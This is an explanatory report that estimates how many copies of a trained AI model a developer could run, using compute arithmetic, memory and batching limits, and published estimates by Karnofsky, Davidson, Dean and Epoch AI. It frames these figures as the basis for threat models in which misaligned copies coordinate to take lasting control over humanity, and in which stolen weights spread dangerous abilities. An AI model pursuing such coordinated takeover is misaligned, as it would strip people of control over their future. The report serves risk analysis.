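# How the gap between the cost of training an AI model and the cost of running it affects takeover and proliferation risks

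## Why does a model cost so much more to train than to run?

A developer pays once to produce an AI model, which is called training, and then somebody pays each time the model does any work, which is called inference. For leading models, training is enormously expensive and each use costs little. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work), while a running instance needs a few dozen. A developer that has trained a model can run as many copies of it as its chips allow, whereas a medical school has to train each surgeon from the start.

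Calculating how many that is takes only a little arithmetic, and most disputes about this subject are over the inputs.

A finished language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted until the model does its job well. Anyone who has the file containing these numbers can run the model on suitable hardware. The model takes in and produces text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. To produce each token, chips do many multiplications and additions with the parameters. This work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

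Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. These "mixture-of-experts" models divide much of the network into blocks, called experts, and send each token through a few of them. The Chinese model Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token, according to its developers' technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). The parameters used for a token, called the active parameters, determine how much arithmetic that token takes, while the total number of parameters determines how much memory the model fills.

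### Two rules of thumb

Write N for the number of active parameters and D for the number of tokens in the training data. Then, roughly:

- producing one token takes 2 × N FLOP
- training the model takes 6 × N × D FLOP

Both rules come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training begins with the same calculation, because the model has to predict each token of the training text. A backward pass then works out how to change every parameter to make the next prediction a little better. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the first calculation, or four operations per parameter, which brings the total to six. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, uses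 the same accounting, and *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes six times the active parameters as the widely adopted estimate for mixture-of-experts models too.

The rule works well for real models. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. From these numbers, the rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure as in Epoch AI's database.

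A token costs only three times as much in training as in use. The gap in total cost comes almost entirely from the number of tokens, since training processes trillions and answering a user's question takes a few thousand.

Training a model takes about 6ND operations and generating a token takes about 2N, so the computation used for training could generate about 3D tokens, or three times as many as were in the training data. That number doesn't depend on N, the number of active parameters. A model with twice the active parameters needs twice the chips to train on the same data in the same time, but each token it generates also takes twice as much computation, so the larger cluster generates only as many tokens as the smaller one did.

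To turn tokens into copies, let a copy mean one continuous stream of work by a model. It is neither a separate file nor a separate machine, since a single machine with a single set of weights can carry hundreds of streams. If training took T seconds, and each copy produces r tokens a second, then the chips that trained the model can run this many copies at once:

**copies = 3D / (T × r)**

The formula assumes that the developer uses the whole training cluster for inference and that the chips run as efficiently during inference as during training. The second assumption is too optimistic, as the figures below show.

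### One model, worked through

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters, out of 1 trillion in total, on 20 trillion tokens over 100 days. Such a model would not be unusual in 2026. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, and the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 40 times as much computation as this hypothetical one.

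The standard unit of hardware is Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. No cluster sustains its peak speed, so the figures in the table are based on 40% of peak.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Speed needed to finish in 100 days | 1.2 × 10²⁵ / 8.64 million seconds | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
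| Chips, at 40% of peak speed | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ / (4 × 10¹⁴) | about 3,500 H100s |
| Cost of one output token | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| Output of the same chips | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ / (2 × 10¹¹) | about 7 million tokens per second |
| Copies at 50 tokens per second each | 7 million / 50 | about 140,000 |
| Copies if inference uses the chips a quarter as well | 140,000 / 4 | about 35,000 |

In spot checks for Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), leading models served customers at between 30 and 60 tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second, toward the fast end of that range, a single copy would need about 38,000 years to use as much computation as its training did.

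The 40% utilization figure is generous. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35% for this kind of training, and at 25% the developer would need about 5,600 chips. If the chips also ran at 25% during inference, this change alone would not affect the number of copies, because the formula depends only on the ratio between training and inference utilization.

In practice, chips work less efficiently when running a model than when training it. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, used a theoretical model of serving costs to find that chips typically do a third to a fifth as much useful arithmetic per second when they produce text as when they process a prompt, where they can handle all the tokens in parallel as they do in training. The last row of the table uses a quarter for this reason, and even that may be too high for some set-ups. DeepSeek-V3 is a useful check because its developers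 disclosed so much. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 chips similar to the H100 for about 54 days. Erdil calculates that an efficient way to serve the model to customers who value speed highly is to have 54 H100s handle 247 requests at 116 tokens a second each. At that ratio, 2,048 chips could run about 9,400 copies, whereas the formula gives 82,000 at the same speed. A provider that cared less about speed would get closer to the formula, but a count of copies based on FLOP alone will probably be several times too high.

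### The smallest machine

Memory explains most of the shortfall. It also sets a floor under the hardware that anyone needs to run the model at all.

The invented model's trillion parameters take up 1 terabyte at 8 bits (one byte) each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 13 chips. Servers usually hold eight chips, so the practical minimum is two servers, or 16 H100s. Developers can also round the weights to 4 bits, which may reduce the model's quality but lets it run on a single eight-chip server.

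Running the model takes 16 chips, against 3,500 for training, a ratio of about 1 to 200. This is far smaller than the tens of thousands of copies might suggest, because someone who wants just one copy still needs enough chips to hold the entire model in memory, and those chips could serve hundreds of copies. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price that both Erdil and the DeepSeek report use, the 16 chips cost $32 an hour. The final training run would cost about $17 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments.

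### Why copies are cheap in bulk

For every new token, a chip must move the weights from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. An H100 can move 3.3 terabytes a second, but it can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. A chip that serves one copy therefore spends nearly all its time fetching weights.

The remedy is batching. The machine fetches each weight once and applies it to the next token of many copies. Erdil gives the time per token, for the simple case of one chip and a model that uses all its parameters, as the larger of two quantities:

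- time to read the weights: bytes per parameter × N / memory bandwidth
- time to do the arithmetic: 2 × N × number of copies / chip speed

Only the arithmetic grows with the number of copies, so an additional copy costs almost nothing until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters. On an H100 with 8-bit weights, this happens at about 300 copies. A mixture-of-experts model needs more copies to reach that point, because their tokens go to different experts and the machine reads nearly all the parameters while each token uses only a few. For the invented model, which has ten times as many parameters in total as it uses per token, that point is near 3,000 copies per machine.

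Reading the weights also limits speed. Sixteen H100s need at least 19 milliseconds to read 1 terabyte, so each copy in a large batch can generate at most about 53 tokens a second. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, can halve the time per token, Erdil estimates. Adding chips also helps, but only up to a point, because the chips must exchange results at every layer of the network, which takes time. By Erdil's calculation, DeepSeek-V3 can't exceed about 215 tokens a second on H100s, no matter how much a provider spends. A developer with 3,500 spare chips can therefore run many copies at ordinary speed, but can't use those chips to run one copy thousands of times faster.

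### Long contexts

Batching is limited by the memory each copy needs for itself, and this limit matters most for the kind of work that would make a population of AI copies dangerous. This memory, called the KV cache, stores intermediate results for all the text the copy is working with (its context). It grows with every token, and copies on different tasks can't share it.

The invented model's weights leave about 280 gigabytes of memory free on each 16-chip machine. Running 140,000 copies on the training cluster means about 640 on each machine. If the model's cache is as compact as DeepSeek-V3's, which Erdil puts at about 60 kilobytes per token, each copy has room for some 7,000 tokens of context, roughly the length of a long magazine article. An AI agent halfway through a programming job may need 100,000 tokens, which would limit each machine to 46 copies and the whole cluster to about 10,000.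 Linking more chips into each machine recovers part of the loss, because more copies then share one set of weights.

Epoch AI found the same effect on newer hardware. It modelled Kimi K2.6, which has 1 trillion parameters and 32 billion active, on racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, and adjusted the results to fit 111 test runs. In its simplified calculation, the gains from batching end at about 870 simultaneous users per rack when requests read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000, and at 130 users when requests read 25,000 tokens. Epoch estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second for the short requests and 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, a 40-fold difference.

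Part of that fall comes from the computation needed for reading, not from memory. Reading a token takes about 2N operations, the same as writing one, so a copy that reads a lot for every word it writes uses far more computation than the writing alone requires. The invented model's 140,000 copies write constantly and read nothing new, unlike most real workers.

### Reinforcement learning

The 6ND rule covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but D doesn't include the reinforcement learning that follows. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good scores. Generating the attempts is inference, at 2N operations per token, and learning from them takes additional compute.

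The omission hardly mattered for DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, because training after the pre-training stages took only 5,000 of the 2.8 million chip-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The share has since grown, though few developers publish it. The coding company Cursor said it used more computation on this later training of its Composer 1.5 model than went into pre-training the base model, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog and so a weak source. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) provides small-scale evidence of the same trend. In its experiments on a tiny 20-million-parameter model, the best share of the training budget for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

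Training that uses more compute lets the developer run more copies of the model afterwards. The developer needs more chips for the training, but the model is no bigger, so each token takes the same compute as before. Suppose the invented model needed another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning within the same 100 days. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at only 5 to 20% of peak speed in this work. At 20%, the developer would need three times the chips and could afterwards run three times the copies. More generally, the formula is total training compute divided by (2N × T × r), corrected for the share of peak speed that chips reach in each kind of work.

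### How the number grows with scale

Developers who train with 100 times as much computation can use it for a larger model, more data, or both. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best split, and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. With 100 times the computation, developers would therefore use ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. If the run takes the same time, the cluster is 100 times larger, but each token takes ten times as much computation to produce, so the cluster can run ten times as many copies of the model. In general, the number of copies grows with the square root of training compute.

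This depends on how developers divide the budget between parameters and training data. Kaplan and colleagues earlier recommended putting most of any increase into parameters, which would have given only about 3.5 times the copies for a hundredfold budget. Developers have since shifted toward more training data. Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply about 20 training tokens per parameter; the invented model has 200 per active parameter, and Kimi K2 has 484. Such models are smaller than the size that would make the best use of the training budget, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers overtrain them deliberately to make them cheap to run. Mixture-of-experts designs also contribute, since *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) finds that the best ratio of tokens to active parameters rises with the number of experts. According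 to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio in models with downloadable weights has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

If the developer of the invented model had kept to 20 tokens per parameter, the same budget would have produced a model with about 316 billion active parameters, and the formula would give 44,000 copies instead of 140,000. Commercial pressure to make models cheap for customers also increases the number of copies a developer can run on the day training ends.

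Fears of a takeover start from that number. The developer already has the hardware to run tens of thousands of copies of the finished model. If the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, enough copies working together might gain lasting control over humanity. The other threat is proliferation, the spread of dangerous abilities to more people and groups. Almost all the expense comes from producing the weights, so anyone who steals them, or downloads them after an open release, needs only 16 chips to run the model, while the developer needed 3,500 to train it.

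## How many copies could the developer of a new model run?

Published estimates range from about a hundred thousand copies to hundreds of millions. All of them divide the developer's computing power by the computing power one AI worker needs. The estimates differ on both numbers, but much more on how much hardware to count. One well-known estimate assumes the equivalent of about 7,500 H100 chips, and another assumes about 80 million.

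The estimates also use different units. Some count copies, each of which is a continuous stream of output. Others count human-equivalent workers, where one worker is as much output as a person produces in a working day, on tasks the model can do. A copy that writes quickly and never stops may do the work of several people, so the number of workers can be higher than the number of copies on the same machine.

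### Copies on the training chips

The simplest estimates assume that the developer runs copies on the chips that trained the model. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made such an estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) for a human-level AI that arrives around 2036. He used a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated the computation needed by comparison with the human brain, and assumed that training would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computation used for training would then be enough for 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million copies running for a year each. That is 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and Karnofsky argues that this many copies could overpower humanity.

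The result depends on a very large training run. To perform 10³⁰ FLOP in a year, a developer would need about 80 million H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The run would also use about 2,000 times as much compute as Grok 4's training run. If a developer reached human-level AI with a hundredth of that training compute, and each copy needed the same amount of compute to run, the developer's chips could run only a hundredth as many copies.

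Karnofsky chose figures that fit an early arrival, and notes that Cotra's central estimates would give even more copies. But he assumes that running a copy takes only a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. Substituting her figure for that number alone cuts the 300 million copies to 30 million.

Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, made the same kind of estimate for a model that already existed. In an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023), Davidson put the number of GPT-4 copies that OpenAI could run on its training chips at about 300,000. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so Davidson had to infer it:

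- Training took roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over about four months (10⁷ seconds), so the chips delivered 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.
- At 20 training tokens per parameter, a budget of that size gives a model with about 500 billion parameters, which needs 10¹² FLOP per token.
- The chips could therefore produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

Davidson expected that the developer could run 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. Davidson assumed that each generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the one before. Training would then take 100 times as much computation, which is enough to run ten times as many copies of a model ten times the size.

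OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 to have between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, fewer than Davidson had assumed for GPT-4. Epoch also estimated that the model was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. At Davidson's 10 tokens a second per copy, that is about 22 million copies, seven times the forecast for GPT-5. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first covers all the chips on which OpenAI ran the model for customers, while Davidson counted only a training cluster. However, a developer can also run copies on chips that it didn't use to train the model, and by 2025 OpenAI had many of these.

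### If tokens stay cheap

In the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner expected far larger numbers, perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, once developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. Aschenbrenner's main reason was that tokens from the best models hadn't become more expensive as the models improved. For example, OpenAI charged less for GPT-4 in 2024 than for GPT-3 at release. Larger models raise the cost of a token, but better algorithms lower it, and Aschenbrenner expected the two effects to roughly cancel. If they do, a developer with 100 times the hardware can run 100 times as many copies, whereas Davidson's assumptions allow only ten times as many.

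Prices are indirect evidence about costs, since a company can also lower its prices by accepting a smaller profit. But Epoch's estimate of GPT-5's size and the trend toward training smaller models on more data both support Aschenbrenner on this point.

Aschenbrenner also assumed that people think rather slowly, equating a person's inner monologue with about 100 tokens a minute. Davidson's figure of 10 tokens a second is six times faster, so Aschenbrenner would count six times as many workers as Davidson on the same hardware.

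The choice of running cost matters more and more as hardware grows. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimated that the supply of chips would allow a training run of between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030. Suppose a developer performs the smaller of these runs in 100 days. Its chips then deliver 1.2 × 10²² FLOP per second, and the number of copies they can run depends on what one copy needs:

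| Assumption about one copy | FLOP per second for each copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| As much as a human brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 10¹⁵ | 12 million |
| A tenth of that, as Karnofsky assumed | 10¹⁴ | 120 million |
| 10 tokens a second; the model grows with the training budget | 5.8 × 10¹⁴ | 20 million |
| 10 tokens a second; each token still takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP | 2 × 10¹² | 5.8 billion |

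The last two rows differ by a factor of almost 300, although the hardware and the speed of each copy are the same. The model in the third row has 29 trillion parameters, while the one in the fourth has 100 billion active parameters, about as many as Kimi K3. Developers' recent models have been closer in size to the one in the fourth row, but nobody knows whether a model that small could do everything a person can.

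The brain figures have a different weakness. Estimates of how much computation the brain performs are very uncertain, and an AI system might need more or less. By contrast, a developer can measure how much computation its language model uses per token.

### Fewer copies, each of them faster

Davidson's 10 tokens a second is slow by current standards, and a developer might prefer fewer copies that each think faster. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the chips used to train a model could run "millions" of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, given the cluster sizes then projected for about 2027. Multiplied together, these figures give at least tens of millions of human-equivalents. Amodei's 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats the description word for word and asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million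 people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

Amodei gives no calculation for the number of copies. The speed comes from a comparison in the 2024 essay, in which a model writes a page in perhaps 20 seconds. If a page has 500 words, that is almost 30 times as fast as an average typist. It is only about four times as fast as a person thinks, if people think at 380 words a minute, as Epoch AI assumes. The 2026 essay gives inconsistent speeds in a single sentence, describing AI systems as working hundreds of times faster than people and then as taking ten cognitive actions for every one a person takes.

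*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how running each copy of a model faster reduces the number of copies a developer can run. The forecast supports *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Dean expected the leading developer to have its own inference chip by then, with 17.8 terabytes of memory that it can read at 720 terabytes a second, about 200 times an H100's rate. The AI model he forecasts for early 2027 has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each.

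To run as many copies as possible, a developer with 1,000 of these chips puts the whole model on each one. This leaves about 11 terabytes per chip for the KV cache, the copies' working memory. Dean calculates that this is enough for 440 copies per chip with 20,000 tokens of context each, or 440,000 copies in total. To produce one new token for each of its copies, a chip has to read the 5 terabytes of weights and the 11 terabytes of cache. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second.

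A developer could instead make each copy faster by spreading the model over groups of ten chips and running only ten copies on each group. The ten chips together read 7,200 terabytes a second and need to read 5.3 terabytes for each token, so each copy produces about 1,350 tokens a second. The 1,000 chips would then run only 1,000 copies. Each copy would be 30 times faster, but total output would fall by a factor of 15, from 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Dean's calculation leaves out delays in communication between chips, so the true loss of output is probably larger.

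Dean guessed that the developer would choose something in between:

| | Early 2027 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for running AI researchers | 4,000 chips (400,000 H100-equivalents) | 10,000 chips (1 million H100-equivalents) |
| Model size | 10 trillion parameters | 2 trillion parameters |
| Copies | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Speed of each copy | 230 tokens a second | 430 tokens a second |

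An H100-equivalent is an amount of AI hardware with the same peak speed as one H100. The 300,000 copies in early 2027 work at about 20 times human thinking speed, so they are equivalent to about 6 million people. At the slowest setting, the same 4,000 chips could run 1.76 million copies.

The 300,000 copies use only 6% of the company's computing power, because Dean expected experiments, training, data generation and customers to need most of the rest. The forecast therefore implies that the company could run more than ten times as many copies if it used all its computing power for them.

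The forecast's summary instead gives about 1 million copies at the end of 2027, each producing 500 words a second. Their combined output would be 2.6 times the total in the table. The table's figure is the better one to use because Dean explains the inputs behind it but not the million. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a later essay from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, imagines a company with 200,000 copies that each work 50 times faster than people, which by speed alone would equal 10 million people.

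Dean presents the 6% share as a best guess, and the chip and the shrinking model both depend on AI systems doing much of the design work. The forecast of total hardware has been close so far. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then. The assumed model size of 10 trillion parameters looks more doubtful, because it is far above the 50 to 300 billion active parameters that Epoch estimated for GPT-5. The comparison is inexact, since Dean measures size by how much a model costs to run, which for a mixture-of-experts model isn't the same as active parameters. If leading models stay much smaller than Dean assumed, the same chips can run more copies.

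### From tokens to working days

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy 7 million AI workers on tasks that GPT-5, its leading model at the time, could already do, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate starts from how much OpenAI's models were actually producing.

Epoch estimated the number of tokens OpenAI produces a day in two ways. The first started from its AI chips, which were equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. OpenAI used 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference. At 5 to 30% of peak speed, these could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second method started from ChatGPT's traffic of around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for companies that use the model through their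 own software, this comes to 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch combined the two methods and got a median of 19 trillion a day.

The calculation also required the number of tokens in a human working day, which is much harder to estimate. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens. An alternative is to count the tokens the model uses to do a person's work. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, has people and models attempt the same software tasks. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, so an eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million.

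| What one worker needs | Workers at 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens a day (human thinking speed) | 80 million |
| 800,000 tokens a day (METR tasks, low end) | 24 million |
| 8 million tokens a day (METR tasks, high end) | 2.4 million |

The METR figures are more useful than the thinking-speed figure because they measure finished work. A model may write many pages of reasoning about a problem that a programmer solves immediately, or translate a document with far fewer tokens than a translator's thoughts would fill. Epoch's median of 7 million is close to the middle of the METR range, which suggests that the thinking-speed figure had little influence on Epoch's estimate. But nearly all the METR tasks involve software, and the number of tokens per hour of human work could be very different in fields such as law or biology.

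Epoch contrasts its result with the older method of dividing computing power by the needs of a human brain. By that method, OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day would support only about 100,000 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, the lowest of the published figures. Epoch mistakenly describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. Its estimate of 7 million workers is 70 times larger, and a factor of 500 would require 50 million.

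Spread over a day, the 19 trillion tokens come to 220 million a second, the output of 4.4 million copies at 50 tokens a second each. A copy running around the clock writes 4.3 million tokens a day. That is the work of 18 people if measured by human thinking speed, but somewhere between half a person's work and five people's by the METR figures. Claims that AI systems work at many times human speed are usually based on how fast they produce words, so they can greatly overstate how much work the systems do.

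### The same estimates, per chip

Dividing each estimate by the amount of hardware involved shows why the estimates differ. The figures for Karnofsky and Davidson assume an H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Copies or workers | Per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, human-level AI around 2036 | 80 million | 300 million copies | 4 |
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 7,500 | 300,000 copies | 40 |
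| Dean, early 2027 | 400,000 | 6 million workers (300,000 copies at 20 times human speed) | 15 |
| Epoch AI, GPT-5 | 480,000 | 7 million workers | 15 |

The totals differ by a factor of 1,000, but the number of copies per chip differs by only a factor of ten. Karnofsky's total is the largest because of the 80 million chips, even though each chip runs only a tenth as many copies as in Davidson's estimate. Aschenbrenner and Amodei don't say how many chips they have in mind, so their estimates can't be checked this way.

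The match between Dean and Epoch is partly luck. Dean assumes a model that is much more expensive to run than GPT-5, and chips that are much better at running models than today's. Dean also converts tokens into people by thinking speed, which gives far more workers than the METR figures do. Epoch's confidence interval, from about 0.8 to 625 workers per H100-equivalent, better reflects how uncertain the number is.

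Epoch's token count, at least, is plausible on engineering grounds. It implies about 460 tokens a second for each H100-equivalent, enough for about nine copies at 50 tokens a second each. That is close to the ten copies per chip in the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter example, where 35,000 copies run on 3,500 H100s.

### How much hardware developers have now

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest developers had at the end of 2025. The last column of the table below is this report's own calculation. It multiplies each developer's hardware by the 15 workers per H100-equivalent implied by the GPT-5 estimate (14.6 before rounding), and assumes that the developer uses all its hardware to run copies.

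| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 25 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 23 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 17 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 15 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 9 million |

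If OpenAI had kept half of its hardware for research and development, as it did in 2025, the other half would have supported about 13 million workers. This is almost twice Epoch's original 7 million, and the whole increase comes from additional chips. The table's 25 million for OpenAI's entire fleet is a rough central figure, because the number of tokens per working day is as uncertain here as in Epoch's estimate. Scaling Epoch's interval in the same way gives a range of 1.5 million to 1.1 billion workers. The figures for the other four developers also assume that their models cost as much to run as GPT-5 and use as many tokens for the same work.

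The hardware estimates are much firmer, though some are firmer than others. Epoch AI estimated how many chips OpenAI had from the 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity the company disclosed. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave nearly the same number, 1.64 million chips. For Anthropic, Epoch relied mainly on a memo to investors written by OpenAI, a competitor. Google and Meta own far more chips than the table shows, but they use many of them for advertising and recommendations, and Google also rents chips to other companies. Epoch had to guess how many were left for their AI labs.

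All these fleets have grown since. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Because newer chips give more computing power per dollar, Epoch concluded that OpenAI's capacity would more than triple during the year. That implies over 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and, at the same rate per chip, more than 75 million workers. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents.

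The five developers together had about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than 40% of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were in operation worldwide. The worldwide estimate assumes a chip takes three months to go from sale to use. If it takes six, about 12 million were in operation. At 15 workers each, the 16 million would support about 230 million.

A developer could therefore run many more copies than its own chips allow if it were able to rent more. Karnofsky expected this to happen, because copies that can do a person's job earn money, which pays for more chips. A company whose model could do most office work might be able to outbid nearly every other user of AI hardware. But several developers with similar models would bid against one another for the same chips, and a government that considered such a model dangerous might not let it run on rented machines.

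Long tasks would reduce all these numbers. GPT-5's 19 trillion tokens a day came largely from chat messages averaging 4,000 tokens, while a long programming job may require 100,000. Epoch AI acknowledges that long tasks lower each chip's useful output, but its estimate doesn't model the effect directly. On the hardware that trained the 100-billion-parameter model, each chip had room for about three copies with contexts of that length, instead of ten. If OpenAI's chips lost output in the same proportion, its end-2025 fleet would support about 7 million workers, not 25 million.

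The number of tokens a task requires matters just as much. If a newer model uses ten times as many tokens as GPT-5 to do a day's work, the same chips support a tenth as many workers.

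## Does longer thinking reduce the number of copies?

The number of tokens per task became much more important in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Getting better answers by using more computation on each task after training is called inference scaling. If the first human-level AI needs a lot of inference scaling, its developer will be able to run far fewer human-equivalent workers than most published estimates suggest, at least at first. How long the shortage lasts depends on how quickly the cost of the same ability falls. In the main estimates, it falls by a factor of 5 to 13 each year.

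### Trading training for inference

To some extent, developers can use more compute for inference to make up for using less in training, and vice versa. Villalobos and Atkinson examined several techniques for doing this in 2023, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists their results. The table gives the largest tradeoff they found for each technique.

| Technique | How it works | Training compute | Inference compute |
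|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | train a smaller model on more text | 16 times | 5 times |
| Pruning | remove the parameters that matter least | about 10 times | about 10 times |
| Tree search | a game-playing program explores possible moves before it chooses one | 40 times | 40 times |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | produce many answers and pick the best | 10 times | 28 times |
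| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | the same | 1,000 times | 1 million times |

Overtraining, for example, can cut the compute needed to run a model to as little as a fifth, but it takes up to 16 times as much training compute. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to reduce either training or running compute by a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

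Most of these trade-offs soon reach a limit. The exception is repeated sampling on tasks where a computer can check the answers, such as writing formal proofs or code that has to pass automatic tests. A developer can then generate a huge number of attempts and throw away the failures, but few tasks can be checked this way. Developers can also combine techniques, but when two work in the same way, the combined gain is usually smaller than the sum of their separate gains. Overtraining and pruning, for example, both shrink the model.

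Reasoning models have since provided better data. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached 70% with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. That is a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, rather than the 1.4 that Ruiloba Portilla gives. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller, because models trained with less compute tend to have fewer parameters and so use less compute per token.

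In the same data, longer thinking stopped raising scores beyond some number of tokens. This was true for every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, although that number has generally risen over time. Models with more training also scored higher at any given number of tokens. So a developer can't bring a weak model to human-level ability just by letting it think for long enough.

### How a developer would split its spending

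Epoch AI shows that a developer who wants to reach a given level of ability with the least total compute should use similar amounts for training and inference.

Suppose a developer spends 1 unit of compute on training a model and 100 on inference over the model's lifetime, and that ten times the training compute would let it cut inference compute by a factor of ten. The total would then fall from 101 units to 20, and users would notice no difference. A developer can save compute this way whenever it spends much more on training than on inference, or the reverse.

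The general result takes one line of calculus. Let T be the compute spent on training and I the compute spent on inference. Suppose that multiplying training by 10^β allows the developer to divide inference by 10^α without any loss of ability. If the developer moves a small distance t in that direction, the total becomes:

**total = 10^(βt) × T + 10^(−αt) × I**

If the original split was already the cheapest, a tiny move in either direction saves nothing, so the slope of this total at t = 0 must be zero. That gives βT = αI, from which the shares follow:

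- training: α / (α + β)
- inference: β / (α + β)

When training and inference trade off one to one, the best split gives half the budget to each. Epoch also works through a case in which ten times the training cuts inference a hundredfold, so α = 2 and β = 1. The best split of 300 units is then 200 for training and 100 for inference. A developer that had split the budget equally could raise training by 26%, cut inference by 37%, and get the same ability for 283 units. Making the same change from the 200/100 split would raise the total to 315.

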